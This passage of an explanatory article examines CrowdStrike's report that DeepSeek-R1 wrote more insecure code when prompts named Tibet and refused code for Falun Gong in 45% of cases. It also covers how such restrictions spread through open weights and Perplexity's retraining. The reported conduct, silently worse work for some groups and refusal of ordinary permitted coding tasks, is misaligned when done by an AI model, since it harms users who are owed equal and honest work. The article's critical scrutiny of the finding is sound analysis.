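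CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write bad code for Tibetans, and suggests that the bad code is a side effect of other training. If DeepSeek trained the model to respond negatively to certain names in political conversations, the model may have learned to associate those names with bad outcomes more broadly, and then done worse work whenever they appeared. The laboratory results on insecure code and malicious advice make it believable that training on one subject could affect a model's behavior on another.

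The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The 19% baseline had no client, whereas the Tibetan prompt added both a place and an industrial control system. Code for industrial equipment might be less secure wherever the equipment is. CrowdStrike's list of instructions includes an industrial control system with no location, which would be the right comparison, but its report doesn't give that rate.

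Chance is also a concern. Each instruction produced only 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers and 19% is about 48. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.038.

The gap of 0.082 is about 2.2 times that. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons with the baseline would be expected to produce three or four such gaps even if the instructions had no effect. The Tibetan figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The result is more interesting because several of the instructions linked to worse code named groups or places the Chinese government considers sensitive, a pattern that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

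Another possible explanation is that the model responds to wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing one grammatical part at a time from programming requests significantly changed how often three other open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, wrote insecure code. Adding "based in Tibet" to an instruction changes its grammar as well as its political content. CrowdStrike's instructions did include "based in the USA", so publishing the rates for all 121 would show how much the extra words matter.

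A better test would take two copies of one model, give political training to only one of them, and ask both to write the same code. Only DeepSeek or a well-funded laboratory could do this at full scale, but others could start with a smaller model.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure code. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the result, though not to dismiss it. No independent team seems to have published a replication, and CEIAS cites the finding without testing it.

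The same experiment produced clearer evidence about refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes its written reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and included a detailed plan for the code, but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

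### How one country's restrictions reach users elsewhere

DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and use to build a product. The download excludes the filters in the company's app but includes whatever the company trained into the weights. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

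The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They don't appear to require DeepSeek to restrict a model offered only to foreigners, although other Chinese laws might. But a company may find it cheaper to train one model that is legal at home and release it everywhere. If so, a user in Nairobi gets Chinese limits because of an engineering decision, even though no government has asked for them there.

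The developer in Nairobi may not know about them either. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. Some versions of SEA-LION, the Southeast Asian model family, also started from Alibaba's models. AI Singapore trained those versions further, so they may not repeat Chinese positions, but somebody would have to check.

Open weights also make the restrictions easier to remove. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Outsiders could not have done this if the model were closed. But retraining takes money and skill, and the people doing it need to know what to look for. A developer building an assistant for farmers will test it on crop diseases and probably never ask about Falun Gong. The company that retrains the model also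 chooses the new answers, so users then rely on its judgment instead of the original developer's.

Choosing an American model doesn't entirely avoid the influence of Chinese state media. According to a study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from media coordinated by the Chinese state, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The models probably learned these phrases from ordinary web text. Being able to reproduce a phrase doesn't mean a model endorses it, but a government that publishes enough text can influence foreign models without regulating their makers.

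Restrictions a product inherits from its underlying model won't affect all its users equally. A clinic in Madrid that ran Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish might never notice them, but a patient who wrote to the same assistant in Chinese could.
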